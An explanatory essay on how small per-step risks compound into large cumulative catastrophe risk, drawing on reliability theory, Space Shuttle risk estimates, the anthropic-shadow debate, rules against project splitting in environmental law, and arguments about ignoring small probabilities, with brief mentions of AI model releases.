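# Cumulative catastrophe risk: how individually acceptable risks add up, and how the total can be limited

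## How small risks add up to a large one

Cumulative catastrophe risk is the probability that an activity causes at least one catastrophe across all the times people do it. It can be large even when the risk each time is small. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% over 100 repetitions and 63% over 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to flights, years of running a nuclear reactor, rocket launches and releases of AI models. It belongs to reliability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. According to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, the theory began with nineteenth-century marine and life insurers, who needed to calculate profitable premiums.

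### The basic terms

*Per-step risk* is the probability of catastrophe from one unit of activity, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) or a model release. *Cumulative risk* is the probability of at least one catastrophe over all the steps counted. *Total risk*, which many writers call absolute risk, is the risk from all sources combined. An airline can work out its own cumulative risk over ten years and still know little about the total risk to air passengers, because other airlines fly too.

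*Marginal risk* is the risk that one more system or action adds to a *baseline*, the state of the world used for comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also defines it relative to a chosen baseline, and contrasts it with absolute risk, which can rise without anyone detecting it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by releasing an AI system. The 0.01% does not measure how likely such an acquisition was before the release.

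A *risk threshold* is a level of risk above which a company or regulator will not accept an activity. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold must specify both a likelihood and a severity. A *risk budget* is a fixed total of risk that someone divides among steps, causes or actors, whereas a threshold can apply to a single step.

### Equal steps

Let p be the chance of catastrophe at one step. The chance of getting through that step safely is then 1 − p. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, the chance of getting through two of them is (1 − p) × (1 − p). NIST applies the rule to a computer that needs two working microprocessors: square the chance that one survives, and the result is the chance that the pair does. For n steps the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, and everything else is a run with at least one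 catastrophe:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 100, the chance of a clean run is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, which leaves 0.095.

When n × p is small, the cumulative risk is roughly n × p, which is accurate enough for most purposes. For example, 100 steps at 1 in 1,000 come to about 10%. This estimate is always slightly too high, because it counts a run with two catastrophes twice, while the exact formula counts it once. The overestimate, as a share of the true figure, is about half of n × p, so it is 0.5% when n × p is 0.01 and 5% when n × p is 0.1. At n × p = 1 the approximation is too inaccurate to use, since it gives 100% where the exact answer is about 63%. Even then, n × p is still the expected number of catastrophes. An activity with a 1 in 1,000 risk, run 3,000 times, causes three catastrophes on average and has a 95% chance of causing at least one.

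The chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% when (1 − p)^n equals one half. This takes about 0.693 / p steps, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 69 steps at a risk of 1% per step, and 693 steps at 1 in 1,000.

| Per-step risk | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
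| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | practically 100% |

The entries hardly change along a diagonal, because the result depends almost entirely on the product of the per-step risk and the number of steps. Making each step ten times safer therefore leaves the cumulative risk almost unchanged if customers respond by taking ten times as many steps. To set a risk budget, one can solve the formula for the per-step risk. Keeping the cumulative risk over 1,000 steps at or below 1% requires a per-step risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000.

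These figures apply before the first step is taken. For someone who has already taken 68 safe steps at a known risk of 1%, the chance of catastrophe on the 69th is still 1%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 69 steps is again about even. The safe steps have not lowered the risk either. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA officials had treated earlier successful flights as evidence that a known fault was tolerable. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

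### Steps whose risk changes

Few real activities carry the same risk every time, so the general measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer, because it gives the rate at one instant and can change the next. Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, lists "force of mortality" as another name for it. The term applies only to permanent failures, such as human extinction. For machines that return to service after a repair, NIST uses a separate measure, the rate of occurrence of failures.

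To get the cumulative risk, add up the hazard over the whole period, call the sum H, and compute

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp is the exponential function. For separate steps with small risks, H is close to the plain sum of the per-step risks, whether or not they are equal.

When a hazard rises over time, compounding the risk from an early period underestimates the total. One example in NIST's chapter is a car fuel pump that becomes more likely to fail as it wears. The pump runs 800 hours a year, and about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. The chance of failure in the first year is only about 3%, and compounding that over five years gives about 15%, half the actual risk.

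A falling hazard has the opposite effect, and can even keep the cumulative risk below a fixed limit. If an activity has a 1% risk at the first step and that risk halves every 40 steps, the hazards never add up to more than about 0.58, however long the activity continues, so the cumulative risk never exceeds about 44%. If the risk stayed at 1%, the cumulative risk would pass 50% at the 69th step and continue towards certainty. The halving time is realistic for rockets. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically fell by half over about 40 flights. But it fell because engineers removed each hidden fault after it came to light, often through the loss of a rocket, and this is impossible after a catastrophe that leaves no one to fix the fault.

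Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) used NASA's final risk model, which drew on thirty years of flights, to estimate the space shuttle's risk at earlier dates. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, then changed in jumps. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after the loss of Columbia cut it by about 35%.

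If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the first 25 flights, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights was about 89%. Challenger was lost on the 25th. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because its builders already knew about the Challenger and Columbia accidents and used them in the estimate.

### Why the unit matters

A per-step risk means little until one knows what the step is and how many there will be. If an aircraft has a 1 in 10 million chance of a catastrophic failure in each hour of flight and flies 60,000 hours before retirement, its lifetime risk is about 60,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.006, or 0.6%. The exact formula gives 0.598%. If it flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, its yearly risk is 0.03%. An airline with 1,000 such aircraft has a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year and should expect six over the life of the fleet.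 These figures all follow from the same hourly risk, but a reader who saw only one of them could be either reassured or alarmed.

People often confuse units even when the arithmetic is easy. A "1-in-100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but it sounds like something a homeowner will probably never see. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* explains that a house in such a zone has a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage.

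Regulators in different industries also write their limits in different units. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite a British nuclear limit, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the nuclear limit is about 1 in 88 million per hour. That is roughly eleven times looser than the aviation limit, although the unconverted figures differ by a factor of 100,000. This comparison is still rough, because the two limits concern different harms.

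The choice of unit can also change what people are willing to do about a risk. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked why so few American motorists wore seat belts in the 1970s. They estimated that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On those figures, not wearing a belt on any one trip is hardly foolish. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 over fifty years of driving, which raised the chance of a fatal accident to about 1% and of at least one disabling injury to about 33%.

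They then tested both ways of stating the risk on 79 people, most of them students. Of the 41 who saw the single-trip figures, four (10%) thought the information would change their use of belts. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear a belt more often. Support for mandatory protection was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. The experiment was small and measured only intentions. Each group also read a short statement that argued for or against belts, so the difference cannot be attributed to the risk figures alone.

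### One actor many times, or many actors once

The n in the formula can grow because one actor repeats a step or because many actors each take it once. The cumulative risk is 9.5% whether one company takes a 1 in 1,000 risk 100 times or 100 companies each take it once. But a company that repeats a step can keep count, learn from near misses and decide to stop. When 100 companies take one step each, every one of them can truthfully report a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the 9.5% total goes unrecorded unless someone outside adds up their figures. This is one reason why limits on single steps can fail to limit the total risk.

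With driving, a tiny risk is repeated over each motorist's lifetime and across the whole country. The travel survey that Slovic and colleagues used put American car and truck travel at about 163 billion person-trips a year. At 1 death in 3.5 million trips, that implies some 47,000 deaths annually. Slovic and colleagues thought motorists and safety officials disagreed because motorists looked at their own small risk while officials looked at the national total, and that each side was partly right.

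The risk of driving is best measured by the expected number of deaths, because other people keep driving after a fatal crash. After a catastrophe that struck everybody, a second would hardly matter, so the important quantity is the chance of at least one. To calculate it, n has to include the steps of every actor able to cause such a catastrophe.

The compounding formula assumes that the steps are independent, as Slovic and colleagues state in a footnote to their lifetime figures. A single hidden fault that affects many steps breaks that assumption. The formula also assumes that p is known, but Feynman found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over 100 flights, the engineers'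 figure gives a 63% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure gives 0.1%.

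## When the risks are linked or their size is unknown

The compounding formula requires a single figure for the per-step risk, and for many dangerous activities nobody has one. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should have put the chance of losing a shuttle within 100 flights at about 32%, midway between the 63% and 0.1% that the estimates imply. Averaging the per-flight figures first and then compounding gives 39%, which is too high. The error is modest here but can be very large.

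### One fact behind every step

If every step of an activity carries an independent risk of 0.1%, the cumulative risk over 1,000 steps is 63%. An activity that nobody fully understands might instead have a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of carrying a 1% risk at each step. The risk at the first step is again 0.1% (10% of 1%), but the cumulative risk over 1,000 steps is only 10%. If the activity is dangerous, a catastrophe within those 1,000 steps is almost certain (99.996%), so the cumulative risk is practically equal to the 10% chance that the activity is dangerous.

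The steps here have a *common cause*, a single fact that makes either all of them dangerous or none of them. Someone who knew that fact could treat the steps as independent, but for anyone else each step gives a little evidence about all the others, which the compounding formula does not account for. The risks from AI developers who build their models by similar methods may also have a common cause.

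Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality. The chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, is a curve that drops steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out. For a curve of that shape, the average of its values at several points is never lower than its value at the average point. In the example, the average chance of a clean run is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.00004, or about 90%, while the chance at the average risk is 0.999^1000, or 37%. So when p has one fixed but unknown value, compounding its average overstates the total risk. The error is negligible over a few steps. After ten steps, compounding the average gives 1.00%, and the correct total is 0.96%.

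This result holds only for the average. People more often give their best guess, which for this activity is that it is harmless. Compounding a risk of zero gives a cumulative risk of zero, but the correct figure is 10%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the best guess is wrong.

| Steps | Total if the risk is known to be 0.1% | Total if there is a 10% chance of 1% per step | Chance that the uncertain activity is dangerous, after that many safe steps |
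|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% | 0.0005% |

Most of the risk comes from the early steps, because an activity that is dangerous will usually cause a catastrophe soon after it starts. Half of the 10% risk comes from the first 69 steps, and 95% of it from the first 300. A rule that stopped the activity after 500 steps would therefore remove almost none of the risk. Finding out before the first step whether the activity is dangerous could remove most of it.

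Linking risks does not reduce the expected number of accidents. Over 1,000 steps, both activities cause one catastrophe on average if people continue after each one. With the known risk, the catastrophes happen one at a time. With the uncertain risk, which links the steps, there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about ten. An insurer or an airline might prefer the known risk, but the linked risk is safer when the catastrophe can happen only once.

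Rockets also fail most often in their first flights, partly because the rockets themselves become safer over time. In the example above, by contrast, the danger stays the same and only the observer's estimate of it changes. Benjamin and colleagues compared 19 launch systems and found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, against about 7% of all launches. Ten of the first 19 Atlas rockets failed.

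### What a safe record proves

A run of safe steps lowers the estimate of an unknown risk but doesn't change a known one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the chance that it would have produced the record, then divides by the sum of these products. If an activity initially has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of carrying a 1% risk per step, the overall risk at the first step is 0.1%. A harmless activity always gets through 100 steps safely, and a dangerous one does so 36.6% of the time. After 100 safe steps, the chance that the activity is dangerous is therefore (0.1 × 0.366) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.366), or 3.9%, and the risk at the next step falls to 0.039%.

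The probability falls this much only because a risk of 1% per step would probably have caused a catastrophe within 100 steps. If the dangerous version had a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, 100 safe steps would lower the probability of that version from 10% to only 9.9%.

The *rule of three* helps when nobody can list the hypotheses in advance. If n trials pass without an event, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance of an event per trial, is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no events is roughly exp(−n × p), which falls to 5% when n × p reaches 3. After 100 trials without an event, the bound is therefore about 3%. The true risk could still be higher, but then the chance of seeing no events in 100 trials would have been less than 1 in 20.

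Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a bound. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event at the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2), so 100 steps without an event give 1/102, or about 1%. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if every value of p between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely at the start. That assumption is pessimistic for a machine designed not to fail, since it puts the chance of failure on the first trial at 50%. Jensen's inequality applies here too. Compounding 1/102 over the next 100 steps gives 63%, but the correct figure under Laplace's assumption is 50%, because each further safe step would lower the estimate.

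By either rule, a short safe record is weak evidence that a risk is as low as 1 in 10,000. The 95% bound falls to that level only after about 30,000 safe steps, and after 100 it is still 300 times too high. The chance of getting through 100 steps safely is 90% at a risk of 1 in 1,000, 99% at 1 in 10,000 and 99.99% at 1 in a million, so 100 safe steps barely help to tell these three risks apart. Anyone who claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 after 100 safe steps is relying on other evidence, such as engineering analysis, component tests or experience with similar machines.

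### The Space Shuttle

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one when Challenger took off in January 1986. From that record, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on the risk per flight, and Laplace's rule puts the risk on the 25th flight at 1 in 26. The record did little to settle the dispute between managers and engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so the record should have shifted the odds towards the managers by a factor of about 1.3. The loss of Challenger then shifted the odds towards the engineers by a factor of 1,000.

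NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to bring the 95% upper bound on the risk down to the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman granted that no practical number of tests could measure so small a risk. But he pointed out that a larger risk would produce near failures and occasional accidents within a reasonable number of trials, and that NASA had already seen both.

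The record of other rockets was better evidence than the shuttle's own short record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and doubted that special care could reduce it to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubles the risk per launch. NASA officials objected that the rockets Ullian counted had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

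He also used partial failures to estimate risk. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that engineers had not yet solved. NASA management's figure for the engines was 1 in 100,000.

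The formal estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle varied just as widely:

| When made | Who made the estimate | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Just after Challenger | Science Applications International Corp. | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA, with a partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
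| 1998 | NASA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA, with full models after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Benjamin and colleagues list all of these except the one from just after Challenger, which comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The newspaper also reported that the same company later revised its figure to 1 in 248 to account for improvements to the boosters and the orbiter. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the whole programme had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

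NASA's retrospective estimates of the risk on early flights, beginning with 1 in 12 for the first, were higher than any its engineers had suggested. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relayed a Florida Today report of slightly different figures, probably from the same work: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Those figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and only about a 7% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. Yet even a risk of 1 in 9 is just below the 12% upper bound implied by those 24 successes.

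The evidence available before Challenger was enough to reject the figure of 1 in 100,000. In 1983 Weatherwax came within a factor of three of the retrospective estimate, largely by consulting failure data. John Shannon later told Florida Today, as shuttle programme manager, that "there was no way to know at the time", but that is true only of the exact figure.

### When the formula gives too low a total

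If the per-step figures are right, the cumulative risk is at least as high as the largest of them and no higher than their sum, however the steps are linked. For 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, that allows anything from 0.1% to 100%. Common causes lower the total towards the bottom of that range. In practice, the formula gives too low a total mainly when the per-step figure is wrong, either because the risk has grown since someone measured it or because the estimate left out a way for a small failure to become a large one.

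If a risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and grows by 1% with each step, the cumulative risk after 300 steps is 85%, compared with 26% if the risk stays constant. There would still be an 84% chance of getting through the first 100 steps safely, and an observer who relied on that record would expect the risk to stay low. The shuttle's risk rose in this way when NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank. Hamlin also found that risk can increase when managers trade safety margin for performance. Before Challenger, NASA planned to run the engines at 109% of their rated power instead of 104%, to lift heavier payloads. Feynman reported that, judging from some data on the materials, this would halve the time before turbine blades cracked.

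Faults can also build up unnoticed. Imagine a machine in which each flight has a 1% chance of leaving an undetected fault, and any two faults together destroy it. The risk over the first ten flights is 0.4%. Compounding that early rate over 100 flights gives about 4%, but the actual risk is 26%, because faults from earlier flights remain in the machine. Inspection can reset the fault count if the inspectors' limits leave enough margin. NASA had originally let an engine run for only half as long as two test samples had run without failure. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, but in later tests cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds.

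A failure in one part can also cause a failure in another. If two barriers each fail independently 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the failure of the first has a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the second, both fail about 1 time in 920. In both shuttle losses, damage spread from one part to another. On Challenger, hot gas escaped past a seal in a booster and struck the external tank, which ruptured. On Columbia, foam from the tank punctured the wing, and hot plasma entered during the return to Earth. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions. They estimate that the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time of Challenger's last flight, and still about three times before the 87th flight.

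### Can survivors learn from having survived?

All these ways of learning from a record assume that somebody would survive to see a catastrophe in it. If the catastrophe is human extinction, every record that anyone examines will be free of it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates from such records are systematically too low. The anthropic shadow is the set of catastrophes that people could not find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to find them. For example, nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 km across had struck the Earth within the last million years. They argue that the lack of such a crater therefore does not show that such impacts are improbable.

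Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which has probability P of happening in a given period and which humans would survive with probability Q. If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, people who exist afterwards will find an eruption in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true probability, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. On this view, if each step in the earlier example risked extinction, 100 safe steps would not justify lowering the 10% to 4%.

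Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. He agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. But survival is also much more likely when eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

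A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose geologists find one eruption, which was not fatal, in the past 11 periods, and Q is 0.1. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. If people do survive, the chance of exactly one eruption is 39% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower, which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. The two comparisons together favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency of 1 in 11 is a fair guide. On Thomas's reading, the 5.5-fold correction comes from considering only the comparison among survivors, though he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to make out.

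Much of the appeal of the case for the shadow comes from an analogy. Someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching none. Thomas answers that this holds only if the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small ones. The existence of humans after a long history is like the designed net, because it depends on how often fatal disasters happen.

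Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and would still be alive if its people had died out. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence. An Earthling with the same geological facts differs from her only in knowing "I am the Earthling", and he sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

Thomas is persuasive on the arithmetic, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence. It remains open whether people may count their own existence as evidence in the ordinary way. A safer Earth produces more people in total, and on some theories, learning which person one is should shift belief towards worlds with fewer people, where extinction comes early. Thomas sets this aside and holds that confidence that a coin will land heads should match its known chance, however many people the result would bring into existence. He expects the point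 to be controversial.

The dispute affects estimates of extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the extinction rate is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who made this calculation in 2019, worried that a species may need a long time to develop the ability to study its own past, so that any species able to ask the question would find a long record. If humans had only just reached that stage, the record would provide no information about the rate once corrected for this effect. Thomas objects that the correction takes it as given that humans lived long enough to become observers, although this is itself strong evidence of a low rate.

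Some estimates avoid the problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) bases its estimate on when the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. The paper concludes that such a disaster strikes a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

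These arguments concern natural hazards with long records. Thomas notes that there is much less evidence about catastrophes from new technologies. Even if survivors can learn from their own survival, a technology in use for 20 years provides only 20 years of evidence, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 14% on the annual risk.

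## Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

Anyone who must keep each step below a risk threshold can do so by taking smaller steps. Suppose an activity has a total hazard H, so its cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−H). If the operator divides it into n equal steps and finishes in the same time, each step carries a hazard of H/n. For any threshold t above zero, using more than H/t steps brings each step below t, but the total hazard is still H.

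A hazard of 0.1, for example, gives a cumulative risk of 9.5%. A regulator who refuses any step with a risk above 1 in 1,000 would refuse this activity as a single step, but would approve it as 200 steps with a risk of 1 in 2,000 each. If the regulator tightened the limit to 1 in a million, the operator could split the activity into 200,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 2 million each, and the cumulative risk would still be 9.5%.

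A threshold for each step limits the total risk when the number of steps is also limited, because n steps with a risk of at most t each have a cumulative risk of at most n × t. A limit on the risk per year is harder to evade, since dividing a year's activity into smaller steps doesn't change that year's risk. But risk still accumulates over the years, so an activity that runs for a century at a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year has a cumulative risk of 9.5%.

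Splitting need not be deliberate. Many companies release software in small updates because small changes are easier to test, and towns grow by a few houses at a time. When reviewers compare each step only with the situation just before it, total risk can rise gradually through increases that each look small, which is called *risk creep*. A hundred successive increases of 1% multiply a hazard rate by 2.7, although no reviewer sees an increase of more than 1%. David Krueger, an AI researcher, uses the splitting argument against AI companies that count only the risk each new model adds.

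The splitting argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. That paradox depends on the vagueness of the word "heap", but this argument uses only exact numbers, and n steps of H/n add up to H.

### Split projects in environmental law

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. An agency could avoid the statement by dividing a project into parts, none of which had a significant effect. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a body in the White House, issued regulations that barred agencies from breaking an action into small parts to avoid a finding of significance. The regulations also required them to consider cumulative impacts, including those of "individually minor but collectively significant"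 actions over time.

According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the Council dropped the definition of cumulative impact from those regulations in 2020 and restored it in 2022. It revoked all its regulations under the Act in February 2025 and made the revocation final on 8 January 2026. *NEPA Without CEQ*, a law-journal article, explains that the regulations were easy to remove because the Council's power to make rules came from an executive order, not a statute. Agencies still had their own procedures, but the Department of the Interior (2026) has moved most of its procedures into a handbook outside the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a railway in Utah, that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil drilling that the line would encourage. The statute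 still requires environmental review, but no government-wide regulation now obliges agencies to add up small actions.

The European Union still has its rule against splitting, which comes from the Court of Justice. In 1999 the Court found that Ireland had broken the directive on environmental impact assessment by exempting forestry and peat-extraction projects based on size alone. The Court reasoned that if authorities ignored the cumulative effect of projects below a threshold, all projects of a certain type might escape assessment even though together they were likely to have significant effects. Ireland then lowered its thresholds, according to a summary by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. In 2004 the Court ruled against Spain for treating 13.2 km of railway as a separate project when it was part of a line of about 250 km between Valencia and Tarragona. *Environmental impact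 assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of the Court's rulings, has a separate heading for project splitting.

Rules of this kind require an authority to assess the total effect, but they don't limit it. An authority that has assessed the combined effect of digging up twenty peat bogs may still approve digging up a twenty-first. Someone also has to decide which projects to assess together. That is fairly easy for a railway, because its two ends mark the extent of the project, and much harder for bogs that different owners dig up in different decades.

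### Whether anyone may ignore a small probability

A *de minimis rule* allows people to ignore risks below some small probability. It goes further than a threshold, under which people consider a small risk and then accept it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, illustrate the difference with a patient who accepts but does not ignore a high risk of side effects, because the medicine does so much good.

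In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued against ignoring small chances. He granted that people may be right to ignore a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally killing one person. But he thought a nuclear engineer must consider the same chance of killing a million people, and must also consider any small chance that many components each carry every day. Suppose each of 1,000 components in each of 100 reactors has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. With 100,000 components in total, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is 63%, though engineers who rounded each component's risk down to zero would expect none.

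Parfit's remedy was to count each small chance at its actual size and multiply. He also applied this to voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large marginal state had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the country had 200 million people. The expected benefit of the vote was therefore twice the average benefit per American of electing the better candidate, which could easily justify going to vote.

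Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that repetition creates a dilemma for the rule of ignoring small risks. If a chemical has a 1 in a million chance of killing each person exposed to it, a town of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of a death, and its council may decide to ignore the risk. If 5,000 such towns decide the same, about five people can be expected to die, and the chance of at least one death is 99.3%. Applying the rule to each town separately therefore treats a practically certain death as negligible. Applying it to the whole population over time requires the regulator to foresee every later exposure, including exposure to chemicals that nobody has introduced yet. That is more than decision-makers can know, and the rule was meant to save them effort.

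No fixed threshold for negligible risk works for every population either. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10^12, which some have called obviously negligible, would mean 100 million deaths in a world of 10^20 people. A regulator also can't ignore a risk just because it is too small to detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, from 0% to 0.5%, from 1% to 1.5% and from 10% to 10.5%. Each substance causes about five deaths among 1,000 exposed people, but the higher the baseline, the harder those deaths are to detect. Doctors can identify the five victims of the first substance. With the second, they can say only that exposure caused about five of fifteen deaths, and with the third, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from chance.

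Their last argument applies even to a single choice. If one of two otherwise identical playground paints has a tiny chance of causing cancer and the other has none, the second is plainly better. Someone who rounds the chance down to zero must call them equally good. This violates *dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it is better in some circumstances and worse in none. Yoaav Isaacs (2016) connected dominance with cumulative risk in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*. He argued that anyone who ignores small probabilities and keeps to dominance must approve arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

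Suppose a wheel has two million slots, and a stranger offers a woman one cent for each slot she agrees to make fatal. She ignores any risk below one in a million, and each slot adds only a 1 in 2 million chance of death, so she accepts every offer. She now has $20,000 and is certain to die when the wheel spins.

### The best defence of ignoring them

Refusing to ignore any probability also has awkward results. The usual alternative to ignoring small probabilities is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and choosing the option with the highest sum. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second has an expected value of ten lives, and many people would choose it. But the same reasoning works for any probability, however small, if the prize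 is large enough. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow, and a victim who cannot rule out the reward seems obliged to hand it over.

In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays $2 for one toss, $4 for two, $8 for three and so on. Half of all players win only $2, but the expected payout is infinite because every possible length of the game adds $1 to it. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would stop counting after 19 tosses and value the game at $19. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends ignoring very small probabilities in this way, however large the prize. He argues that people who maximise expected value in such cases will very likely end up poor and close to death, needlessly.

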